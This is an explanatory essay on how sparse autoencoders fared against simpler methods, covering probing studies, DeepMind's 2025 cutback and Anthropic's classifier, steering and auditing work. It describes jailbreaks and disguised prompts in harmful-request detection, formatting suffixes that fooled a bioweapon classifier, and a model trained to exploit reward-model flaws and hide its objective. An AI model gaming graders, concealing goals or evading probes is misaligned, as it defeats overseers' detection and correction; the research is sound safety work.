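To build a probe from an autoencoder, they recorded the model's activation on the last token of each text and converted it into latents. They then fitted a linear classifier to the latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them. The main baseline was the same kind of classifier fitted directly to the activation, called a dense probe because it uses all the numbers in the activation. They also tried four other standard methods, including a small neural network and decision trees.

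In one of the datasets, the task is to say whether a named athlete plays basketball. Gemma Scope has a latent that an AI model described as "references to basketball teams, players, and related sports terms". A probe that used only this latent had an AUC of 0.943, compared with 0.995 for the dense probe. If 100 basketball players were each paired with each of 100 other athletes, the latent would rank the wrong athlete higher in about 570 of the 10,000 pairs (again counting ties as half), and the dense probe would do so in about 50.

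A sparse latent can lose points this way by staying at zero. In an invented example, it scores three basketball players at 6, 4 and 0, and three other athletes at 0. It ranks six of the nine pairs correctly and ties on three, which count as half, for an AUC of 7.5 / 9 = 0.83. It gives no false alarms, but it scores the third player the same as the other athletes. The real latent may have failed for other reasons. The dense probe can use any other information about basketball in the activation. Adding more latents usually helped, which is why the study's main autoencoder probes used more than one.

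Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder probes would help someone who already had the usual methods. For each dataset, they chose the baseline that did best on validation data, which they kept separate from the test data, and recorded its test score. Then they added the autoencoder probes to the options and chose again. Choosing on validation data matters because someone who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test score can find a winner by luck.

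With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score went down slightly. The researchers had expected to lose there, since an autoencoder throws away some information. They had more hope for the difficult conditions:

- They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They changed the share of "yes" examples to anything between 5 and 95 percent.
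- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the kind of text in the test, for example by translating it.

The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often performed worse than the baseline on a new kind of text. In one dataset, the best latent for recognising the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after the researchers translated the test into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent had recognised the bridge in several languages, but evidently not every latent works across languages.

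Dictionary size hardly mattered either. Autoencoders with about a million latents did no better than those with 16,000, and less sparse autoencoders did best. The researchers also compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma model and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. Two years of work on larger autoencoders and better reconstruction had improved results on this task very little.

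### Early successes that disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels had published a more favourable account a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline. They also admitted that "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

Their most promising result came from using every token in a text instead of only the last. They gave the probe each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Against an ordinary probe on the last token, the autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2 percent of datasets to 19.6 percent. But the ordinary probe still used only one token. When they built a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, and let both methods use either one token or many, the autoencoder's win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

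This may also explain an earlier result from Anthropic. In October 2024, Trenton Bricken and others there had reported that probes built from latents sometimes did slightly better than ordinary ones. Their baseline summarised a text by taking the highest value of each number in the activation, which works poorly because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't confirm this explanation because they didn't have Anthropic's dataset, which may have been one of the few on which autoencoders really do better.

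Autoencoders also appeared to succeed at finding faults in data. One dataset asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. The latent that seemed to do well on it responded mainly to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A classifier could therefore score well by checking only the last character. The researchers thought only an autoencoder could have revealed this, until Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text to see which tokens it responded to most. Those tokens were also punctuation marks, so the probe could have revealed the fault too.

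Similarly, one latent repeatedly contradicted the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and in these cases the labels were often wrong. For example, the dataset lists "He will can go" as grammatical. Three AI models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on them.

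The researchers thought that autoencoders might still save time in this kind of investigation. Latents come with descriptions and a website for browsing them, while someone using a linear probe has to work out what the probe is responding to. A probe also reveals only the strongest pattern in the data, and the fault may be in the second or third strongest. They thought autoencoders might do better in a contest to find as many problems as possible in a short time.

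Kantamneni and colleagues knew of three studies in which autoencoders had helped with a practical task. In one, suppressing latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. But each study examined a single example in detail, and the quality of the baselines varied. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found only two earlier negative results on practical tasks, one of them by Farrell and colleagues. The shortage of published failures may reflect what people had tested, or chosen to publish, more than how well the method worked.

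One reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even an autoencoder that found every concept the model represents at one layer, with no errors, might have failed the test. The model may have no single concept for "this headline was on the front page". A dense probe can combine hundreds of weak clues into a reasonable answer, but a probe limited to 16 latents can't. The reader also objected that the researchers used the same layer for every task and had chosen the one where the baselines did best.

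A respondent in the same discussion conceded that the choice of layer somewhat favoured the baselines, but doubted that it made much difference. The respondent also conceded that the results matter little to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovering unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues had written in the paper that true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, and that they did not mean to condemn the whole approach. But if latents match the model's own concepts and these are not the ones people need to detect, the method is less useful for safety than many had hoped.

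### How far outside were the critics?

None of the lead authors worked for DeepMind, but two of the three studies had DeepMind researchers as senior authors.

Farrell and Lau did their work in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors. Their only co-author was Arthur Conmy, who had helped build Gemma Scope and later signed DeepMind's announcement that it was cutting back. The probing study also came from MATS, in the group Nanda mentors. A few months after asking for fair baselines in August 2024, Nanda supervised this test of them as the study's main senior author. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who had led the training of Gemma Scope's autoencoders, gave advice and edited the paper.

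*AxBench* was more independent, with no DeepMind co-author. The Stanford group's only visible link to the team was a line thanking Nanda for suggestions on how to choose latents. However, Nanda had proposed the paper's comparison of latents with steering vectors in his list.

These connections make it harder to say that outsiders changed DeepMind's mind. The team was running its own probing experiment at about the same time, and Smith and colleagues attributed the decision to that experiment and "parallel work", some of which their own colleagues had supervised. The connections don't make the negative results less believable. If anything, they make them more believable, because people who had spent a year building autoencoders put their names to results they had reason to hope against. Nanda's suggestion about the punctuation dataset even removed one of the autoencoder's last apparent advantages.

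The two MATS projects may be more accurately described as research that DeepMind's staff directed and other people carried out. A mentor can use such a project to test a doubt without committing the lab's own staff. But the students designed the tests and did nearly all the work. Engels, for instance, came up with the procedure for adding autoencoder probes to a set of baselines.

This kind of arrangement is common at DeepMind. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team had advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. The figure covers all of the team's subjects, many of them unrelated to autoencoders. Shah and Farquhar also believe that the interpretability group's change of strategy significantly influenced researchers elsewhere. With so many shared projects, influence could easily run in both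 directions, and a university paper may partly reflect a view its authors first heard from someone at a lab.

The two MIT researchers have since moved closer to the labs. In May 2026 Kantamneni, listed with an Anthropic address, was a joint first author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper on a different way to read activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They noted that sparse autoencoders can miss concepts unpredictably and that their latents can be hard to interpret. They also tested the new method against baselines on the practical task of finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Kantamneni had asked for that kind of test a year earlier, though several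 co-authors may have wanted it too.

Engels's 2024 paper on multidimensional concepts influenced Olah at Anthropic. By 2026, Engels was a lead author on research from DeepMind's interpretability team and was supervising MATS projects with Nanda.

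## March 2025: DeepMind cuts back its research on sparse autoencoders

While outside groups were comparing Gemma Scope's autoencoders with simpler methods, DeepMind's interpretability team was running its own comparison. The team published it in March 2025, in the post that announced the cutback. Smith and colleagues described the post as a collection of notes that didn't seem a good fit for a paper.

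The team had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders without a good way to measure how well they worked. The researchers wrote that if you type any sentence into Neuronpedia, the latents that activate don't seem to match a crisp explanation. An imperfect tool can still be useful, but they reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. So they looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and where they thought autoencoders might have an edge.

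### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to detect whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. The label depends on the request, not the model's answer, so a harmful request is still labeled harmful when a jailbreak gets the model to comply.

Smith and colleagues predicted that a sparse probe, which uses only a few latents, would do better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. They hoped, as in the MIT study, that a sparse probe would have fewer misleading patterns to learn. If each latent stands for a concept such as violence or danger, the sparse probe should rely on the concepts that matter, which should still be present when the style of the prompt changes.

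The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to make some harmful requests harder to recognise. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful text. For the out-of-distribution test they used different jailbreaks, disguises and collections of prompts, including one of requests that models often refuse by mistake. The dataset had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

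The DeepMind researchers read the activations at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, where the results were most reliable. Each token has its own activation, so they had to decide which tokens to use. Taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt worked best, but using only the marker at the end of the user's message worked almost as well. They guessed that the model gathers information about the request at that marker.

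The team also worked to give the autoencoders a fair chance. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the chat model had learned from ordinary training text formatted as user prompts, but never from the model's own replies in a conversation. After disappointing early results, the researchers suspected that the autoencoders lacked concepts specific to chat. They trained new autoencoders from scratch on chat data, and separately trained the existing ones further on it. Both methods helped by about the same amount, so the team used the second from then on because it took less compute.

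### The linear probe wins on unfamiliar data too

Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the outside studies (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A score of 0.999 means that the probe rated the harmless prompt as more likely to be harmful in about one of every thousand pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt.

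The researchers were surprised at how well the probe did. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda explained that the model still recognised harmful requests when it was jailbroken. The jailbreaks stopped that recognition from leading to a refusal, but the probe could detect it at an earlier stage. He also thought people would be more impressed by the number than they should be, because attackers have had plenty of practice at getting round refusals but hardly any at getting round probes.

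Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

The researchers then trained sparse probes on 2 to 50 latents. With about 20, a sparse probe fit the training data and was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind. But it lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. They tried two ways of choosing the latents and got similar results.

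Accounts differ on how much worse the sparse probes performed. Smith and colleagues called their performance "distinctly worse" in the post's summary, but wrote further down that with five or more latents only a small gap generally remained. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that linear probes did "dramatically better". These descriptions may be compatible, since a small difference in AUROC near the top of the scale can mean many more errors. For example, a hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would misorder ten times as many pairs of positive and negative examples as one with 0.999.

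Another experiment helps locate the problem. The researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation instead of on a few latents, so the probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept. It scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activation for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. If these differences are in AUROC, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell from 0.999 to about 0.951, which means going from misranking one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. With further training on chat data, the difference was still 0.039.

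In the colour example, the autoencoder turned the activation (2, 0.2) into (2, 0), which didn't matter because the 0.2 was noise. If the 0.2 had been a faint sign of harmful intent, no probe could have recovered it from the reconstruction. DeepMind's autoencoders seem to have discarded useful information in a similar way, and the loss mattered mainly when the prompts were unfamiliar.

Smith and colleagues also tried replacing some latents with fresh ones before the further training, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the autoencoder's data. Neither change made a clear difference. They found this curious and wondered whether their test was too noisy to detect improvements.

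### A fault in the data

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing unintended differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. The sets also differed in formatting, such as brackets at the end of a prompt. The team removed these differences before the final comparison.

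The cleaning probably helped the linear probe too, since without it the probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new data. So the autoencoder may have lost to the probe partly because the researchers had used it to improve the probe's training data. Smith and colleagues acknowledged this. They weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that an ordinary probe can expose similar faults. They also pointed out that the fault is in the data, not the model. Researchers could therefore use open dictionaries for a small model to check data intended for a much larger one.

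The question-mark latent also shows a weakness in the original prediction. A sparse probe will avoid shortcuts only if they are harder to express in latents than the concept it is meant to detect. Harmful intent apparently had no dedicated latent, unlike the question-mark shortcut.

### What the failure could mean

By the time they wrote up the experiment, Smith and colleagues were no longer confident that even a perfect autoencoder should have beaten a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They considered four explanations:

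- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, perhaps because the people who label the data disagree about what counts.
- The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the necessary concepts may be missing from the dictionary.
- Misleading patterns may have latents that are just as clean as those for the real concept.

The researchers suspected a mixture of these explanations. If the second or third is right, better autoencoders might solve the problem. The first would be more serious, since it would mean that a method could work exactly as intended and still fail to give people the concepts they need. If the fourth is right, removing misleading latents by hand might help, but the researchers had already done much the same thing when they cleaned the data.

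One reader expanded on the first possibility. If the model has its own concept that nearly matches what people mean by harmful intent, and the autoencoder has found it exactly, the autoencoder would describe the model correctly and still perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. The reader proposed testing how well each method predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. That would have been a better test of whether latents match the concepts a model uses, but weaker evidence of whether they help with monitoring, where a developer wants to catch a particular kind of request. Nanda acknowledged in the 80,000 Hours interview that the autoencoder might be "doing its job right", but he was content with a probe that could assemble the concept he wanted.

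### Sam Marks's objection

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind's team was drawing a conclusion about the wrong thing. In an exchange on X, Nanda had written that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better at this task. Marks thought a sparse probe might still generalise no better than an ordinary one, even if an autoencoder split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing. In his view, the experiment tested a different idea, that classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If that idea is false, it is a limitation of interpretability in general, and Marks saw no strong reason to have believed it in the first place. He was glad that researchers were trying practical tasks, but disappointed by their judgement in choosing them.

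Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. Members of his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved. But he argued that if people were going to justify autoencoders by their usefulness, autoencoders ought to be useful for something like detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a result slightly worse than the linear probe's. The size of the gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoders were bad.

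Marks accepted some of Nanda's other evidence but thought only some of it, such as poor reconstruction and muddled latents, counted against autoencoders specifically. When an obvious method from outside interpretability performs better, he argued, it suggests that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. He counted most linear probes among these outside methods, since someone who uses a probe only as a classifier never examines the direction it has found.

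Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that he agreed with most of what Marks had written. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved towards evaluations and other work with model internals. He also thought autoencoders were still underperforming relative to the effort the field had put into them.

Marks was right about the sparse probes, as I think most readers of the exchange would agree, and Smith and colleagues had conceded much of the point in their own post. But his objection doesn't explain the result of the reconstruction experiment. The probe in that experiment could use any number of directions, so its losses can't be due to a mistaken belief in simple classifiers. They came from the autoencoder's failure to preserve information, which is evidence against autoencoders by Marks's own criteria.

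Marks also described a test he would consider fair, in which people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had earlier trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were entangled. They then removed latents that seemed to be about gender, without needing any examples that separated the two. Someone later found that deleting the gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but said there could be harder cases where deleting words would fail.

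Another member of DeepMind's team replied that autoencoders now seemed to belong with clustering and similar techniques, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but sometimes divide it up poorly. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably do better. Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated autoencoders that way. He had not fully appreciated how many people hoped for "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a near-complete and highly accurate account of what a model computes, and he thought they had good reason to be disappointed.

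People still disagreed somewhat about what interpretability is for. Marks put only about 35 percent of its expected value in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. He saw more value in cases where nobody can collect the data needed to isolate a problem. For example, a model might tell users either what it believes or what the users believe. If the two agree in every available example, no set of labels can train a probe to tell them apart. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

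The two sides were closer on method than their argument suggests. During the exchange, Marks promised to write about which practical problems interpretability researchers should work on. His first piece, *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* (2025), explains why the question matters and argues that researchers should show their methods beating other methods "in a fair fight". Like DeepMind's team, he wanted tasks that could be defined without reference to interpretability, although he was content with toy problems. He had made this argument in a talk in August 2024, the month Nanda asked outsiders to compare autoencoders with fair baselines. His later *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* covers how to choose problems, and argues that standard machine learning is better for those that show up readily in a model's behaviour.

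### What the team stopped and what it kept

DeepMind's team said it was giving lower priority for now to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, meaning work to understand and improve the method itself. It also doubted that related methods, including transcoders (which imitate what a layer computes), would transform the field any time soon.

The post includes unfinished research on latents that activate on more than a tenth of all tokens. People often cannot make sense of these latents. Gemma Scope's penalty did little to prevent them, because it depends on the average number of active latents and not on how activity is distributed among them. Two latents that are each active on 10 percent of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 19 percent and another on 1 percent. The researchers added a term based on the square of each latent's frequency. The squares add up to 0.02 for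 the first pair and 0.0362 for the second, so the new penalty discourages the very active latent.

The new penalty removed nearly all the overactive latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. The team hadn't tested whether it helped with steering or probing, and it may have merely split each confusing latent into several less active ones. When a reader raised this concern, one of the researchers answered that they would probably have checked more thoroughly if they had been continuing with autoencoders.

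The team kept autoencoders as a tool. It expected them to be useful for exploring strange behaviour in a model when researchers don't know what to look for, and it said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. It advised others to spend much less time improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. They could instead try to fix a known fault, such as feature absorption, which the Matryoshka autoencoder was designed to fix, or look for ways to train a dictionary of acceptable quality with much less compute.

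The team said it would next study models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before they answer, and the differences between versions of a model. Shah and Farquhar report that the interpretability researchers also went on to work on probes, the method that had performed better, and helped build them into Google's protections against misuse of its Gemini models.

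Nanda's descriptions of the decision vary in tone. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a fireside chat held soon afterwards, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research asked whether the team had given up on autoencoders. Nanda answered "Basically," but said they were still one of several useful tools. He told 80,000 Hours that he had written the announcement "slightly provocatively" because he wanted the field to move some of its effort elsewhere. He added that people had often misread it as a claim that autoencoders don't work.

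### Which reasons mattered

Outside research played a substantial part in the decision, according to the March 2025 announcement. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were "not enough to pivot on their own". They then cited negative results on probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, on unlearning by Farrell and colleagues, and on steering in the Stanford paper *AxBench*. Elsewhere in the post, they mentioned recent work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than autoencoders did.

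Their argument would also have been hard to make without those papers. They conceded that no single failure meant much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited autoencoders. They were worried because clear successes were so rare. A team with one failed experiment can't know how rare successes are without seeing other people's results on other tasks. They thought the few successes with proper baselines were mostly in narrow or artificial settings, although they saw some promise in auditing models and in suggesting hypotheses about text.

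In the exchange with Marks, Nanda gave a longer list of reasons: several practical tests had failed, the known faults of autoencoders had accumulated, and the successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. Among the failed tests he named probing and unlearning, on which members of his own team had supervised outside projects, and he covered the rest with "etc". He did not name steering, the subject of the more independent *AxBench*, but the omission may not be significant in an abbreviated list on social media. His second reason also drew partly on outside work, since he credits a paper by Joseph Bloom and David Chanin with discovering feature absorption, one of those faults.

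Nanda said in the fireside chat that he had become uncertain about autoencoders, and fairly pessimistic about finding a model's true concepts, before the team began its probing project. His "next rationalization" for continuing was that autoencoders could be practically useful. The team tested this, other groups published their own tests at about the same time, and he did not feel "wowed" by the results as a whole. The outside papers therefore probably did not create his doubts. They more likely persuaded the team that its disappointing experiment was typical, and made it confident enough to tell the rest of the field to cut back too.

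The citations also don't show how much the papers influenced the team's decision. Nanda wanted the announcement to change other researchers' priorities, so there was reason to cite as much supporting evidence as possible, even if it had contributed little to the decision.

Google DeepMind said less about outsiders in its later accounts. In December 2025, it put more emphasis on its own mistakes in measuring progress. The team had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and in hindsight thought it would have learned faster from practical tasks. It mentioned poor results on unlearning without saying whose they were. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar explained the cutback in part of a sentence, without naming any outside papers. They wrote that the team had tried autoencoders on a variety of practical tasks and found "primarily negative results".

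Some of this is compression, because Shah and Farquhar were summarising two years of work on many subjects. They may also have been counting the student projects that Conmy and Nanda had supervised. The phrase "a variety" makes more sense that way, since the March 2025 post describes only one of the team's own practical comparisons in detail. If so, their later account includes two of the three outside studies, but as the team's own work. It leaves out *AxBench*, and the March 2025 announcement remains the best evidence that *AxBench* played any part.

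## 2024 and 2025: Anthropic adds baselines and stated limits but keeps its programme

Anthropic's interpretability team kept working on sparse autoencoders while DeepMind's team cut back, but began to compare them with simpler methods. In October 2024, five months after Casper criticised the Claude 3 Sonnet paper for lacking baselines, Anthropic's researchers published two studies with more practical aims, one testing whether latents help to detect requests about biological weapons and the other measuring how steering with latents changes a model's scores on standard tests. Both came out before the Stanford and MIT comparisons, so those comparisons can't have prompted them.

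### Detecting requests about biological weapons

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained two kinds of linear classifier to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. One was an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations. The other used an autoencoder's latents, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero so that people could inspect the rest. The researchers trained both on synthetic prompts, then tested them on other synthetic sets and one set labelled "human". Adding extra biology text to the autoencoder's training data improved the second classifier's results on every set except the human one.

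The results depended on how the researchers reduced each prompt to a single list of numbers. When they took each latent's highest value in the prompt, the latents matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary probe on the synthetic sets. On the human set, using only the last token worked better, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the ordinary probe did slightly better than the latents. Taking the highest value gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, and the researchers thought the classifier might be fitting quirks of the synthetic data. They suggested that a classifier could learn which tokens to attend to, as the MIT group's stronger baseline later did.

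The latent classifier beat the ordinary probe most clearly, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90, on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people. The following March, DeepMind's team found the opposite on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but its linear probe was nearly perfect, so latents had almost no room to improve on it. Anthropic had also trained its autoencoder on data heavy in biology. Each result may be right for its own task, although the MIT group's suspicion that Anthropic had used a weak baseline could apply here too.

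More surprisingly, a classifier trained only on the residual, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, did about as well as one trained on the latents or on the full activation. Bricken and colleagues guessed that shrinkage was responsible but didn't investigate. In the colour example, an autoencoder that understates red turns (2, 0.2) into (1.95, 0), which leaves a residual of (0.05, 0.2). The residual still contains red at a fortieth of its original strength, and a classifier can multiply it by 40. If shrinkage is the explanation, the autoencoder captured the relevant concepts but left traces of them in the residual.

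The latents were most useful for finding a fault in the data. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics. It was active on 10 to 15 percent of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones. The researchers took 300 harmful prompts and added each of three endings that activate this latent, such as a request for an abstract of no more than 150 words. Both the latent classifier and the ordinary probe classified nearly all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless.

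For comparison, they designed a similar attack without latents. They took the individual numbers in the activation with the largest weights, found texts that made those numbers high, and got phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!" These phrases rarely fooled either classifier. Latents therefore beat an alternative on a practical task, as Casper had wanted, but the alternative was rather weak. Running the whole probe over a large collection of text, as Nanda later suggested to the MIT group, would have been a harder test.

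Bricken and colleagues called ordinary activations "a strong baseline" and said they might be preferable when accuracy matters most. They also wrote that many of the hoped-for benefits of latents had yet to appear. They named no outside critic and said they were curious whether latents could beat a method that everyone knew to work well. A team looking for uses for its dictionaries could easily have come to that question on its own. But Casper wrote in *EIS XIII* that members of the team already knew of the general complaint about usefulness, so critics may have had some influence on the comparison.

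### Steering with 29 latents

Golden Gate Claude had shown that turning up a latent can change a model in the expected way. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether this works reliably, using measured scores instead of a few examples, and whether it damages the model. Casper had raised a similar concern about demonstrations chosen because they work.

The researchers picked 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to concern social bias or political ideology. They steered the model with each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and ran every latent through every test, which made it harder to report only the successes. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge, a third (BBQ) measured nine kinds of social bias, and the others measured the model's stated opinions on abortion and immigration.

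For all 29 latents, steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's knowledge, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. Within it, some latents had effects that matched their labels. Turning up one for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent, and turning up one for presenting multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent without reducing accuracy.

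Other latents had effects that were hard to predict from their labels. A latent for discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent as the researchers turned it up from −5 to 5. The anti-abortion latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a latent about immigration changed them by only 3.9 percent.

Anthropic explained that people label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, but adding the latent to the model may not have a matching effect. A latent that responds to discussions of discrimination might make a model more careful about discrimination or more preoccupied with it. The company concluded that steering with latents "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes.

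*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, published by a separate group in November 2024, describes Anthropic's study as concurrent work and notes that the two made similar observations. The two groups ran into the same problem within weeks of each other, so it is hard to argue that either needed a critic to point it out.

The study also fell short of what Casper had asked for. It did not compare latents with ordinary steering vectors, although the May paper had left a rigorous version of that comparison to future work. The researchers did run a small experiment with prompting and were surprised to find it about as sensitive and specific as steering with latents. They reported this near the end, in a list of ideas for later research. Three months later, *AxBench* found that prompting worked far better than steering with latents. The tests aren't equivalent, since Anthropic's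 used multiple-choice questions, but Anthropic had the first hint of the result and did not publish a larger test before outsiders did.

Like the classifier study, this one did not cite an outside critic as a reason. Anthropic presented it as a follow-up to its own demonstrations. The timing and content of both studies fit Casper's criticism about equally well, but the May paper's own list of unfinished work explains each study at least as well as the criticism does.

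### Better dictionaries and a longer list of limits

Anthropic's researchers also kept improving the autoencoders. In January 2025, they published a new training recipe, partly to give outside groups a starting point. It used learned thresholds borrowed from Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind, who had also used them in Gemma Scope.

The recipe dealt with two of the problems the May 2024 paper had reported. A small extra penalty on inactive latents let training revive them. To reduce shrinkage, the researchers replaced the old sparsity penalty with one that levels off as a latent's strength grows. For an arrow of length 1, the new penalty is λ times tanh(4*h*), where *h* is the latent's strength. Because tanh rises from 0 and flattens out just below 1, the penalty is 0.38λ at a strength of 0.1 but almost exactly λ at both 1.95 and 2. Shrinking red from 2 to 1.95 therefore barely reduces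 the penalty.

Here Anthropic credited another lab, as Olah had credited Engels and colleagues, so the company is evidently willing to name outsiders whose ideas it uses. That makes its silence about Casper and other critics of its baselines slightly more informative, though researchers cite criticism less routinely than techniques they have copied.

In March 2025, the month of DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for following a computation through a model. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents takes its input from the activation at one layer and contributes to the model's computation at all later layers. Researchers can then draw a graph, for a single prompt, of which latents influenced which others as the model produced its answer. Anthropic later released code for making these graphs.

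The papers reported that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also described several ways in which the method fails:

- It shows what information attention heads move between tokens, but not why they chose those tokens.
- Some of each activation remains unexplained, and on a difficult prompt the unexplained part can dominate the graph.
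- A graph contains only active latents, so it can miss cases where the important event was that something stayed off.
- The transcoder may reach the model's answer by a different route from the one the model takes.

This list shows some technical progress since the one from May 2024. The cross-layer design was meant to handle concepts spread over several layers, but attention was still a gap. The worry about different routes was more prominent because the claims had become stronger. A circuit is supposed to show how the model got its answer, while an autoencoder describes what is present at one layer.

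The success rate may be the more useful addition for an outside reader. It partly answers Casper's objection to selected examples, though the researchers chose the prompts and decided which results were satisfying. The rest of the list mostly extends limits that Anthropic had admitted a year earlier, so it is weak evidence that critics had any effect.

Anthropic later restated the limits of the 2024 paper too. The original web version by Templeton and colleagues opened with the earlier success on a small model and then listed key results. In May 2026, Anthropic posted a version formatted as a conventional scientific paper, which begins with an abstract. There, after listing the achievements, Templeton and colleagues write that "significant limitations remain", because their set of latents is incomplete and they lack rigorous ways to check whether it faithfully captures what the model computes.

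Both admissions were already in the body of the paper, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph will now see them. This may be only because the paper changed to a conventional format, which requires an abstract. The opening pages of the 2026 version still contain, word for word, the three sentences that Casper had quoted as overselling the results.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's best answer to the demand for practical tests also came out in March 2025. Sam Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams who hadn't been told the objective to find it. The setup resembles a safety audit with a known answer, so it would be clear if a team failed.

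The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use when training chatbots. The researchers had given the model documents describing flaws that such graders supposedly have, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these flaws, including ones it had not seen demonstrated, and to avoid revealing why. Three of the four teams worked out the objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

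Sparse autoencoders helped some of the winners get from a vague suspicion to the training documents that had caused the model's odd behaviour. The researchers could look for latents that were active when the model behaved oddly, notice that some concerned flaws in reward models, and find the documents that activated those latents.

The problem was that the documents were in the data. Google DeepMind later called the project great work but pointed out that a small fraction of the dataset was obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". Semantic search finds texts by their meaning and doesn't require access to the model under investigation. Marks had made the same point that spring in his exchange with Nanda, where he listed search among the simple baselines that had turned out to be surprisingly good. He took this mainly as a sign that training data is easier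 to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

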